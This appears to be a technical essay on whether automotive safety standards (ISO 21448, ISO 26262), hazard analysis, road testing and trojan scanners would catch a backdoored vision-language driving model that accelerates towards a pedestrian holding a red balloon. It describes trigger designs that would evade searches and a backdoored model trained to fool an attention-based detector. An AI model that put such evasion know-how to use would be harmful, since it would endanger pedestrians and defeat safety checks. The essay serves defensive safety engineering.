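The row above was easy to write because Ni and colleagues had already published the trigger. Analysts who don't already know the trigger need a way to generate candidates. ISO suggests a range of methods, and Conrad and Schildbach selected ten as relevant to their planner, including the analysis of requirements, system architecture, boundary values and field experience.

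Many analyses begin with an expert list of conditions. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues built a database of them from an annex to ISO 21448 and a classification by the British standards body BSI. The database divides broad categories into narrower ones, such as environmental conditions into weather, then rain, and then light, medium and heavy rain. The analysts add one condition at a time to a simple driving scenario and discuss with developers how it could affect perception, decisions or braking. The published excerpt covers snow, fog and rain.

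Conrad and Schildbach combined several methods to identify 40 numbered triggering conditions, some with variants, and 14 functional insufficiencies. Many of the conditions do not involve weather. For example, the planner did not account for the German rule that drivers in a traffic jam must leave a lane free for ambulances. The car could wait indefinitely where lanes merged and the right of way was unclear. A stationary queue could enter the planner's six-second horizon too late for a fast car to stop.

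Analysts draw on field experience through incident reports and data from similar systems. Conrad and Schildbach knew of no database of common triggering conditions for trajectory planners, so they borrowed some from studies of lane-keeping systems. A carmaker introducing a VLM would have even less to borrow, and a backdoor unique to its model would not appear in anyone else's records.

In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts draw the system as controllers, sensors and actuators, and ask how each command could cause harm if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration. They then work backwards to describe loss scenarios, which explain how such a command could come about.

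Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, applied this method to a Level 4 car that comes too close to pedestrians. They examined 12 unsafe commands and derived 103 loss scenarios. They removed the scenarios caused by faults and failures, which belong under ISO 26262, and linked the remaining 55 to 18 triggering conditions. One was low sun, which can blind a sensor so that the car reacts too late to a person in its lane.

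Software can also search for triggering conditions. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that varies the layout of a simulated scene and flags layouts in which the navigation software violates a safety limit. Its examples of triggering conditions are occlusion, clutter and narrow passages. Such a search could find the balloon only if someone had included balloons among the objects it can place.

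### Would anyone list a balloon as a reason to accelerate?

An analyst might list a person holding a balloon, but probably for a different reason. The balloon could hide the person's face from a detector, or drift into the road and make the car brake unnecessarily. A red balloon might look like a red traffic light, which would also make the car brake. A green one might look like a green light, and the analyst would then have found an object that could make the car go. Each of these ideas starts from a plausible misreading. A planted response doesn't require the balloon to resemble anything that means "go", so the analyst has no such misreading to start from.

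Analysts are much more likely to list other trigger objects, such as traffic cones, which mark roadworks, or a football rolling into the street, which a child may follow. They would include both because the car should slow down for them, and might then discover by accident that it speeds up. Of the five objects that Ni and colleagues tested, the balloon and the rose are the least likely to be listed.

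In one of the two published analyses, Graubohm and colleagues considered two hazardous behaviours, failing to stop for a pedestrian in the car's lane and leaving the lane towards a pedestrian nearby. An accelerating car also fails to stop, so the balloon could formally fit under the first behaviour. But analysts who ask why a car did not brake tend to think of a missed pedestrian or a misjudged speed. Graubohm and colleagues warn that if analysts forget a hazardous behaviour, they will also miss the commands and causes behind it. In the other analysis, Conrad and Schildbach list 40 conditions. None is an object that makes the car accelerate towards it, although some can lead to "dangerous maneuvers" in general.

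The design of conventional planners helps to explain this. The planner that Conrad and Schildbach analysed calculates a cost for each possible path, and one term in that cost repels the car from obstacles. An obstacle ahead can make the planner slow down or steer away, but nothing in the calculation lets it attract the car. The remaining danger is that an obstacle is missing from the planner's list or is listed incorrectly. Conrad and Schildbach assumed the list was always correct so they could study the planner alone.

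Traffic lights, signs and police officers direct traffic, and analysts already consider what happens if a car misreads them. With a VLM, any object can in principle direct the car, because the model computes its answer from the whole image. Burbano and colleagues showed this with printed signs and an unaltered model. An analyst who asked how written words might affect a VLM could have predicted the result.

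Much current research still treats the problem as one of detection. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (2026) evaluates VLMs as object detectors under SOTIF conditions, and *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) covers lidar object detection. This work matters for pedestrians, but a model could get a perfect score on a detection test and still accelerate towards a person it had detected.

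STPA seems the most promising of these methods if analysts add "the car accelerates towards a pedestrian" to the list of hazardous behaviours. One unsafe command would then be a request from the model to accelerate with a person ahead. An analyst could list a learned wrong response to something in view as a possible cause. This justifies a limiter, though neither it nor further discussion would identify the balloon.

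### A child with a balloon and no attacker

Ni and colleagues illustrate their attack with a girl crossing a road. Someone gives her a red balloon, and the car accelerates towards her. Suppose instead that she bought the balloon at a fair. The car has the same backdoored model, but whoever planted the backdoor is far away and doesn't know she exists.

The girl isn't using the car, so she can't be misusing it, and carrying a balloon is ordinary behaviour for a pedestrian. The passengers haven't tampered with anything. In ISO's table of causes, the effects of a vehicle's surroundings, including other road users, fall within ISO 21448. Judged by what happens on the street, this is a typical SOTIF case, in which an everyday condition makes a car behave dangerously.

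The only malicious act took place earlier, during training. That act may put the event outside the standard's scope, depending on how one reads the exclusion of cybersecurity threats. But at first the engineers couldn't tell a planted response from a chance association in the data. If they put off analysing the balloon until they had proof that nobody had tampered with the model, the car would keep accelerating towards children.

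The standard's way of estimating risk also suits the innocent case better than an attack. Children buy balloons without regard to which cars are nearby, so engineers can estimate how often a car will meet one. An attacker who handed out balloons beside a busy road would make any such estimate worthless. With the figures used above, a fleet of 100,000 cars would drive a billion kilometres a year and accelerate towards someone with a balloon about 450 times, while the acceptance criterion would allow 50.

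These accidental encounters also limit what an attacker can plant without being discovered. A backdoor that responds to a common object, such as a balloon, would cause accidents before the attacker chose to use it, and investigators might notice that the object was present each time. Clause 13 of ISO 21448 requires carmakers to monitor vehicles in use, which gives them a way to collect reports of these incidents. In supervised cars, drivers who braked in time could report an unexplained acceleration before anyone was hurt. In a driverless car, the carmaker would depend on recorded data, such as a log of every request that the limiter blocked. An attacker who wanted to avoid discovery would choose a rarer object, which few people would set off by accident.

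The choice of object also affects who gets hurt. Traffic cones are near road workers, while balloons and footballs tend to be near children, who may be slower than adults to recognise that a car isn't going to stop.

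## Whether SOTIF testing would find the trigger object

If analysts have not listed the balloon as a triggering condition, engineers may still find it through testing. Their success depends more on whether the balloon is present during the tests than on how much they test.

### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas by whether the engineers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. The table gives an example of each.

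| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Engineers have seen the car accelerate towards a person with a balloon | Engineers have seen the car brake for a person without one |
| Unknown | The car would accelerate towards a person with a balloon, but nobody on the team has tried it | The car would brake for a person on stilts, but nobody on the team has tried it |

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarises how engineers handle the two hazardous areas. They evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly and change the function where that risk is too high. They can't do this for unknown scenarios, so they use statistical testing to show that the remaining risk is low enough.

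With a planted trigger, "unknown" describes only the engineers' knowledge. The attacker knows the scenario and can stage it.

### What engineers have to show before release

Under Clause 9, engineers choose their test methods and set validation targets, the values they will use to argue that the car meets the acceptance criterion. One of ISO's example targets is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. They must sufficiently cover the relevant range of scenarios and justify the amount of testing for each method.

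Under Clause 10, engineers test the sensors, the planning algorithm and the actuators, and then the whole system, against known scenarios. Clause 11 deals with unknown scenarios, which engineers can look for by varying scenarios at random, exploring real roads or running test cars for a long time. Under Clause 12, they review all the evidence and recommend for or against release.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) points out that Clauses 6, 7 and 9 allow engineers to evaluate every risk qualitatively. But Clause 7 also requires that no known scenario pose an "unreasonable risk for specific road users". Children with balloons are specific road users, so an unreasonable risk to them is not acceptable just because such encounters are rare.

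### How far a test car would have to drive

Suppose a trigger object comes into view once per 100,000 kilometres, and the model calls for acceleration in 92% of those encounters, the rate Ni and colleagues measured on real photographs of people holding balloons. The car would then accelerate without reason about once per 109,000 kilometres. The chance of driving *d* kilometres without seeing this is e^(−*d*/109,000), which falls to 5% at about 326,000 kilometres. Ten test cars each driving 400 kilometres a day would cover that distance in less than three months.

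A red balloon would probably turn up sooner. If a car passes someone carrying one every 20,000 kilometres, as in the earlier example, about 65,000 kilometres of driving gives the same 95% chance. But no amount of driving in normal traffic will find an object that never appears there, such as a balloon printed with a symbol that isn't on any balloon sold.

Engineers use the same mathematics to show that a car meets its acceptance criterion. Betschinske and colleagues use an annex to ISO 21448 to derive the required test distance. For 95% confidence, the car must drive about three times the average distance that the criterion allows between events, without an event. If one occurs, the car fails, and the test restarts from zero after a modification.

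The criterion calculated earlier allowed one acceleration towards a person per 20 million kilometres, so the test would be 60 million kilometres long. A hundred test cars, each driving 400 kilometres a day, would take about four years to complete it. The table gives the chance that a backdoored car would pass if it accelerates in nine out of ten encounters with the trigger and makes no other mistakes.

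| How often a person with the trigger object is in the car's path | Accelerations expected in 60 million km | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Once per 2 million km | 27 | Almost none |
| Once per 20 million km | 2.7 | 7% |
| Once per 200 million km | 0.27 | 76% |
| Never, until the attack | 0 | 100% |

Real test programmes are likely to be much shorter. According to Betschinske and colleagues, a draft of ISO's technical specification on automated driving suggests that Level 3 cars need about as much road testing as current Level 2 cars. They also examined ten approaches to reducing the mileage, including simulation and routes chosen for their difficulty. All ten had substantial weaknesses, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

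### If the object is on the test list

The main difficulty is knowing which objects to test, because engineers who know the trigger object need only a few trials. At a 92% success rate, two independent trials with a balloon would reveal the response with a probability of 99.4%. The least effective accelerating trigger in the main test by Ni and colleagues was the fire hydrant on LLaVA-1.5, with a success rate of 57.8%, and six independent trials would still reveal the response with a probability above 99%.

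The list could be very long, though, because adding an object to a photograph is easy. A carmaker could use the same kind of editing software as Ni and colleagues, which accepts instructions such as "Add a traffic cone in the street". With 10,000 kinds of object in ten colours and six images of each, the model would have to answer 600,000 questions, which would take one computer a week at one second per answer. If the model also called for acceleration at random on 1.1% of images, about 180 of the 100,000 combinations would produce that answer at least twice in six attempts, few enough for engineers to test again easily.

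Such a search seems well worth a week of computing, but an attacker could defeat it with a trigger that requires two objects at once. There are about 50 million pairs of 10,000 objects, even ignoring colour, and testing six images of each pair would take one computer more than nine years. The attacker could also use a reflection as the trigger, or a condition outside the image, such as the language of the question.

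Current scenario generation methods are not designed for this kind of search. In *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) reviewed 159 papers and concluded that the generated scenarios did not meet the requirements of ISO 21448. They also found that ISO provides no measure of how completely a set of scenarios covers the real world. Most methods derive scenarios from recorded traffic, which would not contain an object that the attacker had not yet used.

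A large number of tests can therefore give false reassurance. Abbaspour and colleagues describe how engineers divide an overall acceptance criterion into validation targets for each class of scenario. For the class "person in the car's path", the earlier criterion of one acceleration in 200,000 encounters would require about 600,000 simulated encounters without an acceleration. If the simulated pedestrians never carry anything, the backdoored model could pass all 600,000.

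### Whether the backdoor would pass validation

Ni and colleagues write that the attack is "unnoticeable under standard performance validation" because the model works well when the trigger object is absent. That claim holds for general question-answering benchmarks but is less convincing for a driving test.

The balloon version of LLaVA-1.5 had a false attack rate of 1.1%, which means it made unprompted calls for acceleration on about 11 of every 1,000 ordinary images. At that rate, a car that makes two decisions a second, or 7,200 an hour, would call for sudden acceleration about 79 times an hour. A test driver should notice this on the first day unless the planner filtered out most of the calls.

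The test driver would notice the fault without learning its cause. Engineers might then train the model further on the images that caused the unwanted accelerations. This could make the backdoor harder to find, because Ni and colleagues kept the false attack rate low by training on the original images alongside the edited ones. Further training on enough clean images might also remove the backdoor, as it largely did when the trigger was a football.

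MiniGPT-4 would be harder to catch in testing, because its false attack rate for sudden acceleration was 0.0% with the balloon, the traffic cone and the fire hydrant. A model that never accelerated without its trigger would pass any test in which the trigger was absent. But zero events in 1,000 images only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.3%. If the decisions were independent, that would still allow about 20 unprompted accelerations an hour.

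Successive camera images are similar, so mistakes would probably come in clusters, but a few hours of driving would still be more informative than the published test. Three hours without an acceleration, or about 21,600 decisions, would bring the upper limit down to one acceleration an hour if the decisions were independent. The results for MiniGPT-4 are consistent with a backdoor that would survive validation on the road, but 1,000 images are too few to establish it.

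### Why the statistics assume that nobody is choosing

The mileage calculation relies on a Poisson model, in which events are independent and their expected number is proportional to the distance driven. Many natural conditions fit this model closely enough. For example, low sun may blind a camera, but it is no more frequent for cars whose cameras handle it badly.

An attacker chooses the condition because the car handles it badly. The trigger object may appear zero times in 60 million kilometres of testing and then 50 times in one afternoon. If the car accelerated in 92% of those encounters, it would cause 46 dangerous events that afternoon, while the acceptance criterion allowed a fleet of 100,000 cars 50 in a year. The test result would still have been correct for the traffic the engineers tested in.

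Putze and colleagues propose a more detailed calculation, which makes it easier to see what the attacker changes. They set an upper limit on the probability of a harm by adding up the following product for every known combination of causes:

> P(T) × P(B given T) × P(E given B and T) × P(H given E, B and T)

T is the triggering condition (the balloon in the running example), B the hazardous behaviour (the acceleration), E the hazardous event (the acceleration with a person in the car's path) and H the harm (the injury). The method assumes that harm comes only from combinations the engineers have identified, so the balloon adds nothing to the total if nobody has listed it.

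If engineers list the trigger object and estimate P(T), the probability that it appears, from ordinary traffic, the estimate will be small. An attacker can make that estimate wrong by bringing the object to the road. P(B given T), the probability that the car accelerates when it detects the object, depends on the car, so the attacker can't raise it after delivery by putting out more trigger objects. Engineers who want a result that holds under attack should therefore set P(T) to one and require the product of the other terms to be small.

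ISO recognises that triggering conditions and scenarios can be linked. Reichenbächer and colleagues report that engineers must account for this dependence when they use exposure to a scenario to argue for lower risk. This would cover the link between balloons and the people who usually appear with them, which ordinary traffic data can show, but data from before an attack cannot show where an attacker will take the balloon.

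### How researchers evaluate a driving model today

Priyadershi and Frtunikj's June 2026 study of Alpamayo R1 is an example of a SOTIF-style evaluation of a driving model. They call each of the 15,968 combinations of a recorded clip and a degraded image a "(clip, attack) pair", although no attacker was involved. They say they did not test adversarial patches. They describe the work as exploratory and not as a way to demonstrate compliance.

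The noise limit for each driving situation was the strongest noise at which the average error of the planned path stayed within 15% of its normal value. Over all the clips, the limit was a noise strength of 50. In four of the six situations with enough clips, the error stayed within 15% even at 70, the strongest noise tested.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj then measured how severe the failures were. When noise or another degradation changed the model's explanation at a stop signal, 11.8% of the resulting path changes fell into the two most severe of six bands, compared with 2.9% for lane keeping. Yet the stop-signal clips had tolerated more noise than the lane-keeping clips. They therefore recommend that engineers state both a noise limit and a severity figure for each situation, and they link this recommendation to Clauses 5, 6, 7 and 12 of ISO 21448.

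This is useful for judging a dirty or noisy camera, but the noise limit would be very unlikely to reveal a backdoor because it is based on an average. On the 1,558 clips the researchers sorted by situation, the average error was about 1.9 metres without degradation, and the limit allowed about 2.2 metres. If a trigger object in one clip moved the planned path by 30 metres, the average would rise by only 2 centimetres. The severity figure would be more likely to reveal the backdoor, provided the test set included that clip.

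*Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* also uses image corruptions instead of chosen objects. Some corruptions made the model's hazard score unstable even though they changed its internal representation of the image relatively little. Test engineers should therefore measure the model's decision directly, including when they search for trigger objects.

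### Searching the model for a hidden trigger

Engineers can also inspect the model itself. The US intelligence research agency IARPA spent several years on this problem, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. One is weight analysis, in which an inspector looks for statistical anomalies in the model's parameters without running it. This is quick and works best on small models when known clean and altered models are available for comparison, but it works much less well on large models.

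In trigger inversion, the inspector works backwards from the unwanted output to an input that causes it. For the driving model, a program would search for a change to the image that reliably produced "accelerate". Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, but it needs a lot of computing power. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, partly because there are so many possible text inputs. A VLM contains such a model and also accepts images, so detecting a trigger in one is unlikely to be easier.

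The programme also found "natural" Trojans, which are exploitable shortcuts that a model learns by itself, such as associating cows with grass. A search might therefore turn up a weakness that nobody planted. That would still be a good result for a carmaker, because such a weakness endangers a pedestrian as much as a planted one does.

*EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for inspecting VLMs without knowing the trigger. The inspector shows 200 ordinary images to the suspect model and to a clean model with the same architecture. For each image, a program measures how evenly the first layer of the language model spreads its attention over the parts of the image. The measure, a form of entropy, is one minus the sum of the squared shares of attention. It is zero if all the attention goes to one part and close to one if it is spread evenly over many. The program flags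 the suspect model if its values differ enough from the clean model's.

Ge and colleagues tested the method on 96 altered and 96 clean models. It detected about 97% of the altered ones with no false alarms, and each check took around four seconds. One of the two architectures was LLaVA-1.5, which Ni and colleagues also used. However, none of the attacks used everyday objects in road scenes as triggers. They used other kinds, such as nearly invisible changes to the whole image.

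The method also has a narrow margin against an attacker who knows about it. When Ge and colleagues trained a backdoored model to imitate normal attention, its detection score fell from 0.906 to 0.813, just above the threshold of 0.8. The attack still worked 70% of the time, down from 81%. They interpret this as resilience, but a slightly stronger attempt might well have escaped detection.

A carmaker would also have trouble finding a clean model for comparison. The clean models in the experiment differed from the reference only by a short round of further training. A model trained extensively on driving data may differ much more for legitimate reasons and cause a false alarm. If the supplier built the model from scratch, there may be no trustworthy reference.

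Another approach is to let a model generate text without a prompt and look for memorised traces of poisoned training data. A scanner called Trigger in the Haystack is based on this idea. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the idea on a text model with a hidden behaviour connected to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the behaviour, and that sample, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have activated it. A driving VLM might similarly generate a sentence that mentions both a balloon and sudden acceleration, but none of these studies tested this.

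A clean result from any of these methods is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe, but a positive result is a good reason to reject it. Repairing the model is riskier than rejecting it because, according to Reese and colleagues, completely removing a backdoor without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem.

### Testing the limiter without the trigger

Engineers can test the independent limiter without knowing the trigger. They place a dummy in front of the car, send the limiter a false request to accelerate, and check whether it blocks the request. If it blocks the request in all of 3,000 independent trials, they can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one case in 1,000 under the tested conditions. The dummies must vary in size, position and clothing, and the trials must include bad weather, because the limiter's sensors also have limitations.

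This makes the argument for safety much easier. Even if the model requested acceleration every time it saw a balloon, fewer than one such request in 1,000 would reach the motor. Betschinske and colleagues report that ISO allows lower validation targets for redundant channels, but only if the channels share no failure modes. If the trigger object also affected the limiter, the 3,000 trials without that object would prove very little.

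### Watching the cars after release

Before releasing the function, carmakers must define how they will do the monitoring that Clause 13 requires. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, cars with higher levels of automation may need a data recorder, which can capture scenarios where the car made an emergency manoeuvre, the driver took over unexpectedly, or the system brought the car to a minimal risk condition (the SOTIF equivalent of a safe state).

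A fleet covers more distance than any test programme can. If 100,000 cars each drive 10,000 kilometres a year, they cover 326,000 kilometres in about three hours. If a trigger object appears once per 100,000 kilometres, the fleet would produce about 25 unexplained acceleration requests a day, and the carmaker could find the problem in the limiter's log within days.

Investigators can find the cause only if the log includes camera images. Reichenbächer and colleagues are developing a way to compress recorded drives into descriptions of how each road user moved, which suits limited storage and wireless bandwidth and takes data protection into account. Such a description would show a pedestrian ahead and a car that sped up, but not the balloon. A carmaker could use the compressed form for ordinary driving and save the images only when the limiter intervenes.

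If the attacker has kept the object out of normal traffic, the carmaker will first learn of it from an attack. Monitoring can then only limit the number of later victims, and its value depends on how quickly the carmaker recognises the pattern and disables the function across the fleet.

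## Where the standards exclude deliberate attacks

Engineers who suspect that somebody planted the car's response to the red balloon may want to hand the problem to the cybersecurity team. ISO 21448 contains two exclusions that seem to allow this, although other wording in the standard suggests otherwise. The scope of ISO 26262 contains no exclusion for attacks.

### The exclusions in ISO 21448

In the scope clause of ISO 21448, ISO lists what the standard does not apply to. Three entries bear on the balloon:

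- faults that the ISO 26262 series covers
- "cybersecurity threats"
- "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which ISO calls feature abuse

The other entries concern physical dangers such as electric shock or a lidar beam that injures someone's eye.

The clause attaches no condition to "cybersecurity threats". Feature abuse is narrower because the action must be deliberate and clearly violate the intended use. In the supervised car, a driver who fixes a weight to the steering wheel so that the sensor registers a hand would probably meet both conditions. If a balloon then makes the car accelerate, the abuse explains why nobody braked in time but not why the car accelerated, so it is a poor reason to drop the acceleration from the analysis. In the driverless car, any feature abuse would have to come from passengers or people on the street.

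SOTIF covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but ISO notes in the introduction that such misuse "excludes intentional alterations made to the system's operation". A carmaker might cite this note to exclude a backdoor, since somebody altered the model intentionally. However, the note limits only what counts as misuse, and a pedestrian who triggers the backdoor by walking past with a balloon isn't misusing the system.

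The exclusions were apparently narrower in the 2019 version of the document, which ISO has since withdrawn. ISO treated "intentional alteration to the system operation" as feature abuse, and its summary of the scope did not mention cybersecurity. The 2022 wording no longer requires an alteration for feature abuse, and it lists cybersecurity threats separately.

A table in the introduction matches the causes of dangerous events to the standards that address them. For an "attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities", it lists only ISO/SAE 21434. But three other causes also fit an object in the street, and the table lists ISO 21448 for each: the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms, reasonably foreseeable misuse "by the user or by other road participants", and the effects of the vehicle's surroundings, including other road users.

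These rows can apply together, because ISO groups them by the source of the hazard. AI insufficiencies are in the group for the system itself, and attacks, misuse and surroundings are in the group for external factors. The accidents ISO 21448 describes often have one cause from each group, such as a weakness in the model and something outside the car that triggers it. If an attacker puts up a poster that misleads an unaltered model, the poster belongs in the row for attacks and the model's weakness in the row for AI, since the table has no rule that the first entry excludes the second.

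This argument is limited because ISO describes the table only as an illustration of how causes map to standards. The scope clause is more authoritative, and it has no exception for an AI insufficiency that an attacker exploits.

### What ISO 26262 leaves unsaid

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 excludes nominal performance from its scope. It also excludes electric shock, fire, radiation and similar dangers, unless malfunctioning behaviour directly causes them. Neither exclusion concerns attacks, sabotage or intent.

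ISO 26262 has no explicit exclusion for deliberate attacks, which could mean that they are in scope whenever they make a system malfunction. The drafters were aware of the subject, since ISO added references to cybersecurity in the 2018 revision. The same ISO subcommittee wrote an exclusion into ISO 21448 four years later.

The drafters may also have thought an exclusion unnecessary, because engineers usually take functional safety to concern accidental failures. The annex on cybersecurity is only informative, so it doesn't require engineers to analyse attacks. The lack of an exclusion therefore means only that an engineer can't use the scope clause to dismiss a safety goal violation on the grounds that someone caused it deliberately. The clause doesn't require anyone to look for sabotage.

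The definition of harm in ISO 26262 also does not depend on intent. It covers physical injury or damage to people, without the word "unintentional" or any similar limit. Koopman and Widen compare it with definitions from other fields, including MIL-STD-882E, a US Department of Defense safety standard that defines a mishap as an event that results in "unintentional" death, injury or damage.

### The wording applied to four cases

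The table applies the wording to four cases that would look similar from the pavement.

| Case | Wording that keeps it in ISO 21448 | Wording that takes it out of ISO 21448 | Position under ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An innocent person carries a balloon past a car with a backdoored model | Vehicle surroundings; AI insufficiencies | Faults covered by ISO 26262; perhaps cybersecurity threats, because of the earlier tampering | In scope if the planted response is a systematic fault |
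| An attacker places the balloon in front of the same car | AI insufficiencies; vehicle surroundings | Cybersecurity threats; the table's row for attacks; faults covered by ISO 26262 | In scope on the same condition |
| An attacker shows a specially designed pattern to an unaltered model | AI insufficiencies; lack of robustness to variations in sensor input | Cybersecurity threats; perhaps the row for attacks | Out of scope as nominal performance |
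| A prankster wears a real stop sign on a shirt | Misuse by other road participants; vehicle surroundings; AI insufficiencies | Feature abuse; perhaps cybersecurity threats | Out of scope as nominal performance |

When an innocent person carries the balloon, nobody on the street is attacking the car, so the exclusion for cybersecurity threats applies only if "threat" includes tampering that ended months earlier. The exclusion for faults is a better reason to remove the case from the SOTIF analysis, because a backdoor fits the description of a systematic fault. But that exclusion only moves it to ISO 26262, so the case remains a safety problem under either standard.

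If an attacker brings the balloon instead, the car receives the same image and accelerates just as hard, but the wording of ISO 21448 leads to a different classification. The attacker is exploiting the backdoor, which is a security vulnerability, so the row for attacks fits well and the exclusion for cybersecurity threats is hard to avoid. Feature abuse fits less well because the attacker isn't using the driving function, though ISO's reference to misuse by other road participants suggests that people outside the car can misuse it too.

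Under ISO 26262, it makes no difference whether an attacker is holding the balloon that triggers the backdoor, because the altered weights depart from the carmaker's design intent either way. A carmaker could therefore leave the attacker out of its SOTIF analysis, but the scope of ISO 26262 provides no similar ground for leaving out the backdoor.

A pattern shown to an unaltered model is the most difficult of the four cases. ISO gives "lack of robustness" to variations in sensor input as one example of what can make a system dangerous when it has no fault, and adds that such factors are particularly relevant to machine learning. The bus-shelter poster that Fernandez and colleagues tested produces this kind of variation. But an attacker designed the poster, and the exclusion for cybersecurity threats has no exception for attacks that work through the camera.

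If SOTIF's exclusion of deliberate attacks applies, neither safety standard covers the case, because ISO 26262 does not address nominal performance. Protecting pedestrians then depends on whether the cybersecurity team treats a poster on a bus shelter as an attack on the vehicle.

Engineers can avoid this gap by separating the model's weakness from the person who exploits it. In the SOTIF analysis, they would record that some printed patterns make the model overlook a pedestrian and call for acceleration, and they would require the car to brake anyway. The cybersecurity team would consider who might put up a poster with such a pattern and how easily. This seems the best reading of ISO 21448 because it applies both the exclusion and the row on AI. The weakness also exists before anyone exploits it, and an ordinary advertisement might trigger it by accident. However, the standard's wording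 does not require carmakers to read it this way.

The stop sign on the shirt would make a car brake, which could cause a rear-end collision. A shirt with a real 50 km/h speed-limit sign would be more dangerous for the car in the running example, on a street where the limit is 30 km/h. A model that mistook the sign on the shirt for a road sign might accelerate towards the wearer.

The prank is deliberate, but it hardly violates the intended use of a car meant to drive among people in all kinds of clothing. The word "clearly" also suggests that doubtful cases should stay in scope. Some people would wear the shirt because they liked it, and engineers would have to consider them anyway. The case therefore belongs in the SOTIF analysis, either as misuse by another road participant or as part of the surroundings.

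The printed signs that Burbano and colleagues used fall between the designed pattern and the shirt. Anyone can print the word "Proceed", but the researchers chose colours that made the sign more effective. The exclusions contain no test for when such a sign is a cybersecurity threat rather than a prank. The distinction could depend on the person's purpose, their knowledge of the model, or the effort they put into the design.

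Model Engineering Solutions' company guide *Differences and synergies between functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity* describes ISO/SAE 21434 as dealing with the risks of "unauthorized actions", which suggests another possible test. Authorisation is a good test for someone who breaks into a vehicle's network, but a poor one for malicious physical triggers, because nobody needs permission to hold a sign on a public pavement and a supplier is authorised to train its own model.

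### The case for leaving attacks to the cybersecurity team

Many practitioners divide the work strictly by cause. *Developments in ISO 26262* (Ward, 2024), by the head of functional safety at the British engineering company HORIBA MIRA, assigns malfunctions to ISO 26262, malicious actions to ISO/SAE 21434, and dangers arising from intended behaviour to ISO 21448. On this reading, the cybersecurity team would handle both the balloon attack and the pattern attack.

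The best argument for this division is that attackers adapt. Suppose a model responds dangerously to 100 kinds of object, and engineers correct its response to the 90 that people carry most often. This might cut accidental encounters with objects that trigger a dangerous response by 99%, but it would do little to prevent an attack, because an attacker would choose one of the remaining ten. The SOTIF cycle of finding a condition, changing the function and testing again suits causes such as low sun, which don't change in response to engineers' corrections.

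Attacks don't occur at a stable rate, so an acceptance criterion based on a guess about an attacker's plans would look precise without being reliable.

The strict reading also has the practical advantage of making one team responsible for each risk. If the safety and cybersecurity teams both have to deal with a backdoor, the safety engineers may assume that their colleagues have checked the supplier, and the cybersecurity engineers may assume that the limiter will stop the car. Both teams could then sign off without testing these assumptions. Even when both do the work, their measures can conflict. For example, a safety engineer may want to send every car a corrected model immediately, while a cybersecurity engineer wants to check the new weights first.

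These arguments are good reasons to have specialists analyse the attacker, but weaker reasons to exclude the car's response from a safety analysis. An attacker can defeat a list of objects by adapting, but not the limiter, because it reacts to the person rather than the object.

The lack of a reliable failure rate can't by itself exclude a backdoor from ISO 26262, because the standard covers programming mistakes, which have no failure rate either. It is a better objection to a SOTIF argument based on mileage, though ISO 21448 also allows qualitative evaluation.

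Making one team responsible works only if that team covers everything the other hands over. Suppose the safety team removes the balloon from its analysis as a cybersecurity threat, and the cybersecurity team accepts the risk because an attack seems too difficult. The backdoored model stays in the car, and a child carrying a balloon can still trigger the acceleration. The teams can avoid this if the safety team remains responsible for the acceleration, which it has already rated ASIL D, and the cybersecurity team covers the ways an attacker could cause it.

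Ward asks how companies should manage the "dependencies, synergies and even conflicts" between the three standards, and he warns that some users of ISO 26262 have a tick-box mentality. His diagram places malicious action and malfunction side by side under the heading "unintended behaviour". ISO 26262 includes "unintended behavior" of the item in its definition of malfunctioning behaviour. An engineer could therefore accept the diagram as a guide to causes and still conclude that the acceleration is malfunctioning behaviour, because the definition concerns what the item does.

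### The case for keeping the weakness in the safety analysis

On the broader reading, an engineer looks for weaknesses in the car before considering who might exploit them. If a printed pattern makes an unaltered model call for acceleration, that weakness was already in the model when the car left the factory, even if an attacker is the first to discover it.

Engineers also can't base a requirement for the car on intent, because the camera doesn't record it. A child with a balloon and an attacker with the same balloon can produce identical images, so a rule that the car must brake for pedestrians "unless someone is attacking it" would be impossible to implement. Investigators would have the same difficulty with the recorded images after an accident, and might need months to establish whether the person holding the balloon knew what it would do.

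The injury is the same whether the trigger is malicious or accidental. Koopman and Widen propose a broader definition of loss, with a note: "Allocation of blame does not affect whether a loss occurred." They wrote this about automated vehicles in general, and several of their examples are accidents in which a company could easily blame someone else. Their proposed definition of risk also includes correlated losses, which a backdoor shared by a whole fleet could cause.

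Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, of the consultancy Adelard, take a similar view in *Impact of security on safety*, guidance published by the University of York. They consider it no longer feasible to treat safety and security separately. They observe that existing vehicle standards address security without integrating it with safety, and they want engineers to take into account the hazardous consequences of an attack. That supports analysing the balloon for safety and security together, but it is advice about good practice and doesn't settle what ISO meant by "cybersecurity threats".

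The argument from equal harm is the weakest of these, because scope clauses routinely exclude serious dangers. An electric shock from a damaged battery can kill someone, as a collision can, yet ISO 26262 excludes it unless malfunctioning behaviour directly causes it. That exclusion is reasonable if another standard covers the danger. Somebody must protect the pedestrian because the harm is equal, but that doesn't settle which standard should require the protection.

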